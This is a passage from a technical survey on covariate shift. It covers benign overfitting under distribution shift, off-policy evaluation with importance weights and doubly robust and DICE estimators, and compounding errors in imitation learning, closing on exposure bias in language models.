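The linear relationship between source and target accuracy doesn't always hold. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% to 95%. When the CIFAR-10 test images had added noise of equal variance in every direction, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation in target accuracy, compared with 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

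The two-direction example shows how a change in covariance can separate models with equal source error. Suppose one model has squared coefficient errors of 0.05 and 0.5, and another has 0.09 and 0.1. Both have a source error of 0.10, but when the variances are swapped in the target, their errors are 0.505 and 0.109. If the target covariance were a multiple of the source covariance, their target errors would also be equal. Tripuraneni and colleagues find a linear relation between source and target error despite a change in covariance because adding features scales one component of the error without changing that component's proportions across directions. Changing the penalty or the type of model can change those proportions.

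Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can even make source and target accuracy negatively correlated.

### Shifts that help and shifts that harm

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, ask what a shift does to benign overfitting. They assume that source and target share the same principal directions. If the shift multiplies the variance of the strong directions by $a$ and that of the weak ones by $b$, the error from noise becomes, up to constants,

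$$\sigma^2\left(a\,\frac{k}{n} + b\,\frac{n}{R}\right).$$

A shift is called beneficial if the target error is below the source error, and malignant if it is above. Some shifts can be either, depending on how overparameterised the model is. One such shift doubles the variance in the strong directions and cuts it to a tenth in the weak ones. With 10 strong directions, 1,000 training examples and noise of variance 1, this shift lowers the error from 0.06 to 0.025 when $R = 20{,}000$, because most of the source error comes from the weak directions. When $R$ is a million, it raises the error from 0.011 to 0.020, because most of the source error then comes from the strong directions.

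The same pattern appeared with real images. Mallinar and colleagues fitted linear interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images reduced their variance and made predictions more accurate than on the originals. Adding noise increased the variance in the weak directions and made predictions less accurate. These data violate two of the theory's assumptions, since the true relation isn't linear and the shifts don't exactly preserve the principal directions.

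Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop the requirement of shared directions and allow any target covariance. They prove that overfitting stays benign if the shift in the strong directions is bounded and the target's overall variance in the weak directions is not much larger than the source's. How the target spreads that variance among the weak directions doesn't matter. The source needs many weak directions, though, because they make a new input nearly orthogonal to the training data.

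Ridge regression can do badly if the target has a lot of variance in the weak directions. Suppose there are $n = 10{,}000$ training examples with noise variance 1. The training data has variance 1 in one strong direction and 0.01 in each of 100 weak directions, while the target has variance 1 in all of them. The true coefficient is 1 in the strong direction and 0 in the weak ones. Without a penalty, noise in the weak coefficients adds an error of about 1. A penalty reduces this noise but also shrinks the strong coefficient, and the best penalty still leaves an error of about 0.017. Tang and colleagues prove that in cases like this, no choice of penalty makes the error fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

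Principal component regression avoids the compromise. It estimates the strong directions from the inputs, discards the rest and fits an ordinary regression on the directions it keeps. Its error falls as $1/n$, which is on the order of 0.0001 in the example. This requires the signal to lie in the strong directions. If a weak direction affects the label, the method discards it, though the source data contain little information about it anyway.

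### Using some target labels

Kim and colleagues (October 2025) study interpolators when some labelled target data are also available. Their method first fits the minimum-norm interpolator to the source data, then changes its coefficients as little as possible to fit every target label exactly. The final model therefore keeps whatever part of the source fit the target data do not determine.

They derive the exact trade-off for inputs of equal variance, and their result also allows the true coefficients to differ between source and target. Suppose each example has 1,000 inputs, and there are 100 target examples, noise of variance 1 and true coefficients whose squares add up to 10. The target data alone give an error of about 9.1. Adding 500 source examples with the same true coefficients reduces this to 5.5. The source examples stop reducing the error once the squared differences between the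 two sets of coefficients add up to about 8.

More source data can also increase the error. With 900 source examples, the error is 9.2 even if the coefficients are identical, because the source interpolator is then close to its double-descent peak.

They also identify "free-lunch" covariate shifts, which reduce the added variance but keep the benefit of the source data. For example, if the source inputs had four times the variance in every direction, the 500 source examples would add only a quarter as much error from noise, and the rest of the error would not change.

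### When the training covariance changes too

*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) changes the covariance of the training and test data together. Its results therefore cover retraining a model on new data, rather than using an existing model on a new target distribution.

Tiny changes can matter in this case. Imanov and colleagues start with one direction of variance 1 and $n^2$ directions of variance $1/n^2$, for which overfitting is benign. They then raise $n$ of the weak variances to $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the change becomes negligible by the usual measures of distance between matrices, but the error from noise rises from almost nothing to 17% of the noise variance. The raised directions are strong enough to absorb much of the noise but too few to spread it thinly.

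Conversely, some very large changes hardly matter. The error from noise is $\sigma^2 v/(1-v)$ for a quantity $v$ between 0 and 1, and changing the covariance in $k$ directions by any amount moves $v$ by at most $3k/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples and 10 directions, that is 0.03. The effect depends on how many directions cross the threshold between those the model learns and those it mostly ignores, so changes are measured by how far they move the logarithms of the variances across that threshold. This bound does not apply to a model trained before the shift. If the target variance in one direction grows a thousandfold, so does that direction's contribution to the model's error.

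The theorems apply to a formula that approximates the true error, and the approximation can fail on real data. Imanov and colleagues amplified the 20 strongest directions a thousandfold in random features of handwritten digits. The formula predicted no change in $v$, but $v$ rose from 0.56 to 0.78 in simulations. They attribute the discrepancy to dependence between strong and weak directions, which the Gaussian theory leaves out.

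### Does size bring robustness?

Tripuraneni and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for experiments in which large models lost less accuracy under shift than small ones. The theorem shows that such an effect needs nothing specific to deep learning. But it compares only models with more features than examples, and the smallest are near the double-descent peak, where almost any change would help. It also assumes that the total variance stays the same. When the total variance changes, the target error can rise with the number of features for some activation functions, although choosing the best ridge penalty prevented this in their example.

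Mallinar and colleagues' formula limits the claim further. A larger $R$ protects against shifts in the weak directions, but the term for the strong directions, $a\,k/n$, doesn't contain $R$. $R$ also measures the dimension of the data rather than the size of the model. When they trained three-layer networks on synthetic data, network width made no qualitative difference. The networks behaved as the theory predicts when there were more input dimensions than examples. When there were fewer, even the "beneficial" shifts gave a higher error than no shift. This second case is more relevant to practical deep learning, which mostly has far more parameters than examples but not more input dimensions than examples.

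Miller and colleagues' results agree with this, since larger models moved along the line relating source and target accuracy rather than above it. Size improved target accuracy by improving source accuracy, and a smaller model with the same source accuracy would have done about as well. Size can also do harm when a shortcut is available, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The evidence supports using a larger model if it is more accurate on the source and accuracies follow a line under the shift, but it doesn't support treating size itself as protection against shift.

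### What the models leave out

Random features stay fixed, whereas a neural network learns its features from the source data. This can change which directions are strong, and so which shifts are harmful. For example, a change of background in photographs could badly hurt a network that learned to rely on the background, but would not affect one that learned to ignore it. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave feature learning to future work. They also study the limit in which $n$, $d$ and $N$ grow in proportion, where a random-feature model can learn only linear functions, so their analysis excludes much of what makes networks useful.

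Most of the theorems also assume that the linear model is well specified. If the true relation is curved, as in the earlier $x^2$ example, the excess error includes a part that a change of covariance doesn't capture.

The largest omission is probably Y|X shift, a change in the relation between inputs and output. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, finds only two earlier articles on how random-feature ridge regression performs out of distribution, and argues that Y|X shift is at least as important to study as covariate shift. Mallinar and colleagues' general formula includes Y|X shift as a separate term, $(\beta_S-\beta_T)^\top\Sigma_T(\beta_S-\beta_T)$, where $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ are the true source and target coefficients. If the coefficient of an input with target variance 1 changes from 1 to 0.5, a model that has learned the source relation perfectly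 still has an excess error of 0.25 on the target, which neither more source data nor more parameters would reduce.

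## How does off-policy evaluation use the same correction?

Off-policy evaluation uses importance weights to estimate how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a news site's rule for choosing which headline each reader sees. The site may want to know whether a new rule would get more clicks before using it, but its records come from the old rule, called the behaviour policy. Importance weights are usually hard to get right because users have to estimate the density ratio, but here the site may know it exactly. If a computer picked the headlines at random and recorded the probability of each choice, the site can calculate the weights from those probabilities and the new rule's probabilities for the same choices.

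### The action as part of the input

Each record has a situation $x$ (what the site knows about the reader), an action $a$ (the headline) and a reward $r$ (1 for a click, 0 otherwise). We can treat the pair $(x,a)$ as the input and the reward as the label. Under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, pairs have density $p(x)\,\pi_b(a\mid x)$, and under the new policy $\pi$ they have density $p(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)$. A reader who sees a headline reacts to it in the same way whichever rule picked it, so the distribution of the reward given the pair doesn't change. This is a covariate shift, and its density ratio is

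$$w(x,a) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi_b(a\mid x)} = \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}.$$

The unknown density of situations cancels.

Suppose there is one kind of reader and two headlines. Headline A gets clicks from 20% of readers and B from 50%. The behaviour policy shows A 90% of the time and the new policy shows it 10% of the time. The average logged reward is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.23$. The weights are $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ for A and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for B, so the weighted average is

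$$0.9 \times \tfrac19 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 9 \times 0.5 = 0.47,$$

which is the click rate of the new policy.

In off-policy evaluation, overlap means that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. If a site always shows the same headline to the same kind of reader, its logs contain no data on how those readers respond to other headlines. The covariate shift assumption can also fail, for example if doctors chose treatments partly on impressions that they didn't record. Choosing actions at random and recording the probabilities rules this out, but rewards can still change later, for example when a headline goes stale.

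### Weighting, modelling, or both

Inverse propensity scoring is importance weighting under another name. The propensity is the probability that the behaviour policy gave to the action it took, and the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

The weighted estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct, but it is often noisy. In the headline example, the mean squared weight is $0.9/81 + 0.1 \times 81 = 8.11$, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 123. The standard error is 6.2 percentage points. It would be 1.6 points if the site instead showed the new policy's choices to 1,000 readers. Self-normalisation lowers the standard error of the weighted estimate to 4.5 points.

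The direct method uses no weights. As *GrowthHacker* (2025) defines it, the analyst fits a model $\hat f(x,a)$ of the expected reward and averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a).$$

This estimate usually has low variance, but it relies on the model being accurate for actions that are rare in the data. If a strong penalty lowers the model's prediction for headline B from 0.5 to 0.3, the estimate falls from 0.47 to $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.29$.

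The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a) + \hat w(x_i,a_i)\big(r_i - \hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

With the bad prediction for B and the right weights, the correction averages $0.1 \times 9 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.18$, which brings 0.29 back up to 0.47. Suppose instead that the reward model is right but the site has lost its records of the probabilities. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the behaviour policy showed B 20% of the time, the weight for B is 4.5 instead of 9, and inverse propensity scoring gives about 0.25. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.47, because the model's errors average zero for each headline, and multiplying them by a wrong weight keeps that average at zero.

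Both cases follow from one formula. If $f$ is the true expected reward and $w$ the true weight, the bias of the doubly robust estimator with fixed $\hat w$ and $\hat f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w - w)(f - \hat f)\big],$$

where the average is over the logged pairs. The product is zero if either factor is. If both models are wrong in the ways just described, the estimate is 0.38, which is too low by $0.1 \times 4.5 \times 0.2 = 0.09$. That is still closer than either method alone, but this isn't guaranteed when both models are wrong.

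The product of the two errors also helps when both models are roughly right. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) shows that this product only needs to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Each model's error can therefore shrink only slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, a rate that flexible methods such as neural networks can often achieve. With 10,000 records, two errors of about 0.1 give a product of about 0.01. The paper's method fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so that overfitting doesn't bias the estimate.

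In large samples, the doubly robust estimator then has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have without further assumptions:

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x,a)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(v(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $v(x)$ is the new policy's expected reward in situation $x$. The large weights multiply only the part of the reward that the situation and action don't explain. In the headline example there is one situation, so the model explains little, and the standard error is 4.5 points, the same as with self-normalisation. But suppose half of readers click on B 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and the site can tell them apart. The doubly robust standard error falls to 2.9 points, while the two purely weighted estimates are as noisy as before.

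### When the population shifts as well

A clinical trial can record its treatment probabilities exactly, but the patients who will get the treatment later may differ from those in the trial. The input distribution then changes in two ways. Kato and colleagues multiply the two ratios, which gives a weight of

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_b(a\mid x)}.$$

Ignoring the first factor can reverse a conclusion. Suppose treatment A works for 20% of young patients and 50% of old ones, and treatment B works for 50% of young patients and 20% of old ones. The behaviour policy gives A to 90% of patients and B to the rest, while the new policy gives B to 90% and A to the rest. At a hospital where 80% of patients are young, the new policy succeeds 42% of the time and the behaviour policy 28%. At a hospital where 80% are old, the new policy succeeds 28% of the time and the behaviour policy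 42%. An analyst who weights the first hospital's records to account only for the change in policy would wrongly recommend the new policy to the second hospital.

The doubly robust estimator for this case is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(x_i,a_i)\big(r_i - \hat f(x_i,a_i)\big) + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_a \pi(a\mid u_j)\,\hat f(u_j,a),$$

where $\hat w$ estimates the combined weight and $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are patients from the new population, whose outcomes nobody has observed. It converges to the right answer if either the combined weight or the reward model is right. But the weight is now harder to get right. In an ordinary trial, recorded probabilities guarantee it, whereas here the analyst must also estimate the population ratio. Kato and colleagues use least-squares importance fitting for this, as does *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026).

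The losses of precision also multiply. In the two-hospital example, the mean squared weight is 3.25 for the population ratio and 8.11 for the policy ratio. The combined weights range from 0.03 to 36 and have a mean square of 26.4, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of only 38.

### Why long sequences break the weights

Many policies make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. A doctor adjusts a dose every week, and the patient's condition in week 10 depends on the earlier doses. In this setting researchers call the situation a state, $s$, and a series of states, actions and rewards a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel, leaving the weight

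$$\prod_{t=0}^{T}\rho(s_t,a_t), \qquad \rho(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

This weight is exact, and the analyst can compute it without knowing anything about the environment. But if the steps are independent, the mean squared weight for a trajectory is the product of the mean squared weights for its steps. With the two headline policies, it grows from 8.11 for one decision to $8.11^{10}$, or about 1.2 billion, for ten. The new policy shows B at least nine times out of ten in 74% of its trajectories. The behaviour policy does so in about nine trajectories per billion, so a log of a million trajectories would most likely contain none.

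Policies that differ much less have the same problem over more steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated programme that decides in each period whether to give a family an extra home visit. The mean squared weight of a single decision is at most 1.64 in every state, but for the whole trajectory it is about 3.8 after 4 decisions, 250 after 16 and more than 5 billion after 64.

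A reward can't depend on later actions, so the reward at step $t$ needs only the ratios up to step $t$. This step-wise weighting reduces the variance, but late rewards still have enormous weights. Self-normalisation doesn't solve the problem either. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) proves for one example that the self-normalised estimate's error also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

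In that example, an agent moves around a circle with an odd number of positions. One policy moves clockwise with probability 0.9, and the other moves counterclockwise with probability 0.9. The mean square of a whole trajectory's weight is $8.11$ to the power of the number of steps, as in the headline example. But by symmetry, each policy spends equal time at every position in the long run. Weighting each step by its own action ratio, 1/9 or 9, is therefore enough to estimate the average reward per step, however long the trajectory is.

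### One ratio for each state

In general the two policies visit states at different rates, so each step needs a second ratio. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$ in the long run, and $d_b(s)$ the share for the behaviour policy. The new policy's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim b}\big[w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big], \qquad w(s) = \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)},$$

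where the average is over steps in the logged data. Hallak and Mannor (2017), in *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation*, call $w(s)$ the covariate shift ratio.

A chain of 100 states shows why the state ratio matters. At each step the behaviour policy moves left with probability 0.51 and the new policy moves right with probability 0.51. The reward is 1 in the right half of the chain. The action ratios are 1.04 and 0.96, so the policies look almost identical, but the new policy spends 88% of its time in the right half and the behaviour policy only 12%. Weighting each reward only by that step's action ratio would give an estimate of 0.12 instead of 0.88. When the state ratio is included, the mean squared weight is about 19 for any length of trajectory. If the weight is instead the product of the action ratios, its mean square reaches about 9 million after 10,000 steps.

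The state ratio has less variance because it is an average. Many paths lead to the same state, each with its own product of action ratios, and $w(s)$ is the average of those products over the behaviour policy's paths to $s$. Using this average is valid only if the future depends on the present state and not on how the agent got there (the Markov property). If a patient's response to a drug depends on all earlier doses, the state has to include them. Then hardly any two paths lead to the same state, so there is almost nothing to average and the state ratio can be as huge as the products. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, the error of any estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the state ratio helps only when the problem has the right structure. According to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), the long-run ratio doesn't grow with the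 number of steps if the influence of the starting point fades fast enough.

### The equation that makes the ratio estimable

The methods for estimating density ratios from two samples don't apply here, because nobody has run the new policy and so there is no sample of the states it visits. The way around this is that the long-run distribution reproduces itself. If states follow $d_\pi$ and the new policy takes one more step, the next states also follow $d_\pi$:

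$$d_\pi(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $T$ gives the environment's response. Writing $d_\pi$ as $w\,d_b$ and $\pi$ as $\rho\,\pi_b$, then dividing by $d_b(s')$, gives

$$w(s') = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\,w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\;\big|\;s'\,\big].$$

The average is over logged transitions that end in $s'$, so it uses only data from the behaviour policy. Liu and colleagues prove that if the new policy has a single long-run distribution and the behaviour policy visits every state, the only solutions to this equation are the true ratio and its constant multiples. Requiring $w$ to average 1 over the data fixes the constant.

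For example, take the two policies from the headline example and suppose action A always leads to state 1 and action B to state 2. The behaviour policy spends 10% of its time in state 2 and the new policy spends 90%, so the ratio for state 2 should be 9. Every transition into state 2 has action B, with an action ratio of 9. The states these transitions start from are typical of the logged data, so $w$ averages 1 over them, and the right-hand side is $9 \times 1 = 9$.

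Hallak and Mannor solve the equation by small corrections. Their rule, in the simple form that Gelada and Bellemare (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, give it, is

$$w(s') \leftarrow w(s') + \alpha\big[\rho(s,a)\,w(s) - w(s')\big]$$

after each transition, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The rule also needs a step that keeps the average weight at 1, which is hard to carry out with a neural network. Gelada and Bellemare therefore multiply $\rho(s,a)\,w(s)$ by a number $\hat\gamma$ below 1 and add $1-\hat\gamma$. This makes the process more stable but biases the ratio towards 1. In the two-state example with $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, the ratio for state 2 becomes 8.2 instead of 9.

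Liu and colleagues solve the equation differently. With continuous states, a log rarely contains two transitions into exactly the same state, so it is hard to estimate the average for each $s'$ separately. They multiply the equation by a test function $g(s')$ and average over all transitions:

$$L(w,g) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\big(w(s)\,\rho(s,a) - w(s')\big)\,g(s')\big].$$

The true ratio makes this zero for every $g$, so they choose the $w$ whose largest deviation from zero over a set of test functions is smallest. If that set includes the new policy's value function (its expected future reward from each state), the error in the estimated average reward can't exceed this largest deviation. They tested the method on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states. Its estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the new policy, and they improved with longer trajectories, while estimates from weighting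 by products got worse.

### The DICE family

DICE stands for "distribution correction estimation". These methods mostly deal with discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. The discounted ratio $\omega(s,a)$, for pairs of state and action, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[\omega(s,a)\big(g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a')\big)\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

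for every test function $g$. Here $s_0$ is a starting state, and the analyst draws $a_0$ and $a'$ from the new policy. The behaviour policy's probabilities don't appear in this equation, so a log without them is enough. DualDICE, from 2019, exploits this by reformulating the problem so that it solves for the ratio and a test function together.

Training is unstable when one function is learned to minimize an objective and another to maximize it, and much of the later work tries to fix this. *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes GenDICE as more stable than DualDICE when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but without the mathematical structure that would guarantee convergence. GradientDICE restores that guarantee for linear models.

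AVG-DICE avoids the second function by directly using the definition of the ratio as an average of products. For each visit to a state, it multiplies together the action ratios so far, then multiplies the result by $\gamma^t$. A regression on the state averages these products over similar states. This average, times $(1-\gamma)$ and the average trajectory length, estimates the state ratio. The method is much simpler, but the products can still grow large. If $m$ is the mean squared weight of one decision and steps are independent, the mean square of the regression target at step $t$ is $(\gamma^2 m)^t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this shrinks over time only if $m$ is below 1.11.

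van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, also do without test functions. Their method, FORE, starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere, applies one step of the new policy, fits a model to the resulting ratio and repeats. With unlimited data and a model that can represent the true ratio, each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, where error means the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For $\gamma = 0.95$, 90 rounds reduce it to 1% of its starting value. Intermediate ratios don't have to fit the model, whereas comparable guarantees for earlier methods needed stronger conditions.

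Two other methods change what the analyst has to estimate. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network that has already learned which states each of many policies tends to reach. It shows that this network implicitly contains the density ratios, so a new task requires no separate ratio estimation. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) estimates the value function from a mixture of one-step and two-step predictions. Looking two steps ahead can reduce the bias of a model that is too simple, but it requires multiplying two action ratios. For the headline policies, this would raise the mean squared weight from 8 to 66.

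### How do the estimators compare?

Researchers usually compare estimators in simulations, where they can run the new policy to find its true value. Che and colleagues used standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 4,000 transitions in trajectories of 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.95$. In tasks with a fixed set of actions, the behaviour policy mixed the new policy with 30% random actions. Most earlier ratio methods did worse than off-policy temporal-difference learning, a sequential version of the direct method that does not correct for the shift in states. AVG-DICE was the most accurate on most tasks and about as accurate as the best alternative on the others.

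However, Che and colleagues tuned AVG-DICE for this setting but ran the other ratio methods with their published hyperparameters. When they changed the discount factor on a simulated walking task, AVG-DICE did worse than both temporal-difference learning and SR-DICE, the best of the earlier ratio methods.

Van der Laan and Kallus compared six methods on a problem with one continuous state variable and one continuous action. They used 10,000 transitions and repeated the test 300 times. Fitted Q-evaluation, another sequential version of the direct method, repeatedly fits the value of each state-action pair to the reward plus the discounted value of the next pair. The two minimax methods use test functions, one method to learn the ratio and the other to learn the value function.

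| Method | What it estimates | Root-mean-square error of the policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-learning | Value function | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, weighted by FORE | Ratio, then value function | 0.052 |
| Minimax weight learning | Ratio | 0.319 |
| FORE | Ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | Ratio | 0.543 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, no weights | Value function | 41,800 |

The last row is extreme because van der Laan and Kallus designed the problem to make unweighted fitted Q-evaluation unstable. The model can represent the true value function, but each round of unweighted fitting multiplies part of the error by 1.22. Weighting the regression by the true ratio lowers that factor to 0.68, so the error shrinks toward zero. In this problem, weighting the rewards directly by the ratio gave errors at least six times as large as using the ratio to train the value model. FORE estimated the ratio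 most accurately but gave a worse value estimate than minimax weight learning, so, as with ordinary density ratios, a more accurate ratio doesn't always give a better final estimate.

The value methods had the advantage of a model that contained the true value function, which a user can't count on. A sequential doubly robust estimator offers some protection:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s_0,a_0)\big] + \mathbb{E}_b\big[\hat\omega(s,a)\big(r + \gamma\,\hat Q(s',a') - \hat Q(s,a)\big)\big],$$

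where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value of a pair. As in the one-step case, it is right if either the ratio or the value function is, and van der Laan and Kallus bound its error by a product of the errors in the two.

None of these methods can evaluate actions that the log doesn't contain. Van der Laan and Kallus modify FORE to count only the rewards before the new policy first reaches a state-action pair outside the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gives a range for the policy's value. For example, if the covered part makes up 90% of the discounted time and contributes 0.5, the value is between 0.5 and 0.6. In simulations with 10,000 transitions and gaps in coverage, the median error in the covered part was 0.007, compared with 0.124 for clipping the ordinary ratio. The comparison favours the new method, since the ordinary ratio is designed to estimate a different quantity.

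Simulations can also make methods that need careful tuning look better than they would in practice. Che and colleagues chose their settings by how close the estimates came to the true value, which a user with only a log doesn't know. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses a more realistic design for one-step decisions. It tunes hybrids of weighting and modelling with an error estimate computed from the log alone. It also gives every model-based estimator the same reward model and covers 270 combinations of dataset, policy, budget and randomness.

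## What happens when a model's own outputs change its inputs?

A model can cause a covariate shift by acting on its own predictions. When a self-driving car has learned from a human driver, its own steering determines its next position, so a small error takes it to a position that the human was never in. The right way to steer from each position stays the same, but the distribution of positions differs from the one in the training data.

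### Why do errors compound?

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the states the expert visited as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The source is the distribution of states the expert visits, and the target is the distribution of states the learner's own actions lead to. Importance weighting often can't correct this shift, because overlap fails when the learner reaches states the expert never visited. A good driver, for instance, provides no examples of getting out of a ditch.

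Suppose the learner picks the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's states, a task lasts $T$ steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert could have reached, so the probability that it makes any mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, it may reach states with no training data and could then incur a loss of 1 at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. Its expected loss therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$. If its error rate were the same in the states it visits as in the expert's states, it would make only $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average.

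Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do reach this quadratic growth. For example, suppose a learner must repeat the previous bit of a sequence, with a 0.1% chance of error each time. If it always sees the correct previous bit, it makes 0.1 mistakes per 100 bits on average. When it copies its own output instead, one error makes all later bits wrong until another error flips them back, and the average rises to 4.7 mistakes per 100 bits. For a 10-bit sequence copied this way, the average is only 0.055, so a sequence ten times as long has more than 80 times as many mistakes.

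### Expert labels on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects labels from the target distribution. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, then runs that policy and has the expert label each state the policy reached with the action to take. It adds these labelled states to the dataset and retrains on all the data. Each new policy reaches different states, so DAgger has to repeat the labelling and retraining.

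To see why this helps, suppose a policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on its own states, and that a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert starts in control of all $T$ steps and hands them to the learner one at a time, in order, each handover adds at most $u\varepsilon$ to the expected cost, so the total increase is at most $uT\varepsilon$. This bound is linear in $T$ if $u$ is small, as when a driver can steer back to the middle of the road. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

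In each round, DAgger retrains the policy on all the data collected so far, which keeps the average loss over the rounds close to that of the best single policy. At least one of the policies must then do nearly that well on the states it produces. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The error rate can also be higher than in behaviour cloning, because the policy has to be right in more kinds of states.

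Ross and colleagues found that behaviour cloning in a kart-racing game did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training and never did after 15. DAgger helped less in recognising handwritten words one letter at a time, raising the share of letters identified correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the learner's output affects only a small part of its next input, the prediction for the previous letter.

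### When is the quadratic bound too pessimistic?

The bound takes the error rate per step as given and assumes the worst after any mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning can do much better if it uses the logarithmic loss, the same model chooses the action at every step, and the model class contains the expert. Minimising the logarithmic loss is then maximum likelihood for whole trajectories. With $n$ demonstrations by a deterministic expert and $K$ candidate policies, the probability that the learner deviates from the expert anywhere in a trajectory is of order $\log K/n$, however long the trajectory is. The extra cost is at most $T$ times that probability, so it grows linearly with $T$. If $\log K = 10$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost is about 1, compared with about 100 from the older analysis, ignoring constants.

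Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert interactively can improve on behaviour cloning without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. If the expert acts randomly, the shortfall can again grow quadratically.

It matters more whether the model is well-specified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences. If the best available model is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$, the logarithmic loss can select one at a distance proportional to $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. A distance of 0.0001 could become about 0.1 over 1,000 steps.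 In the worst case, every objective that adds up a loss for each step has this problem, including those that interactive methods use. Other methods avoid it in principle, but the known ones are impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general.

### How much does this matter for language models?

Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. A language model trains on text written by people, but when generating, it continues its own text. Researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites earlier work that links exposure bias to made-up content in machine translation, but also a 2019 paper that questions how large the problem is in open-ended writing.

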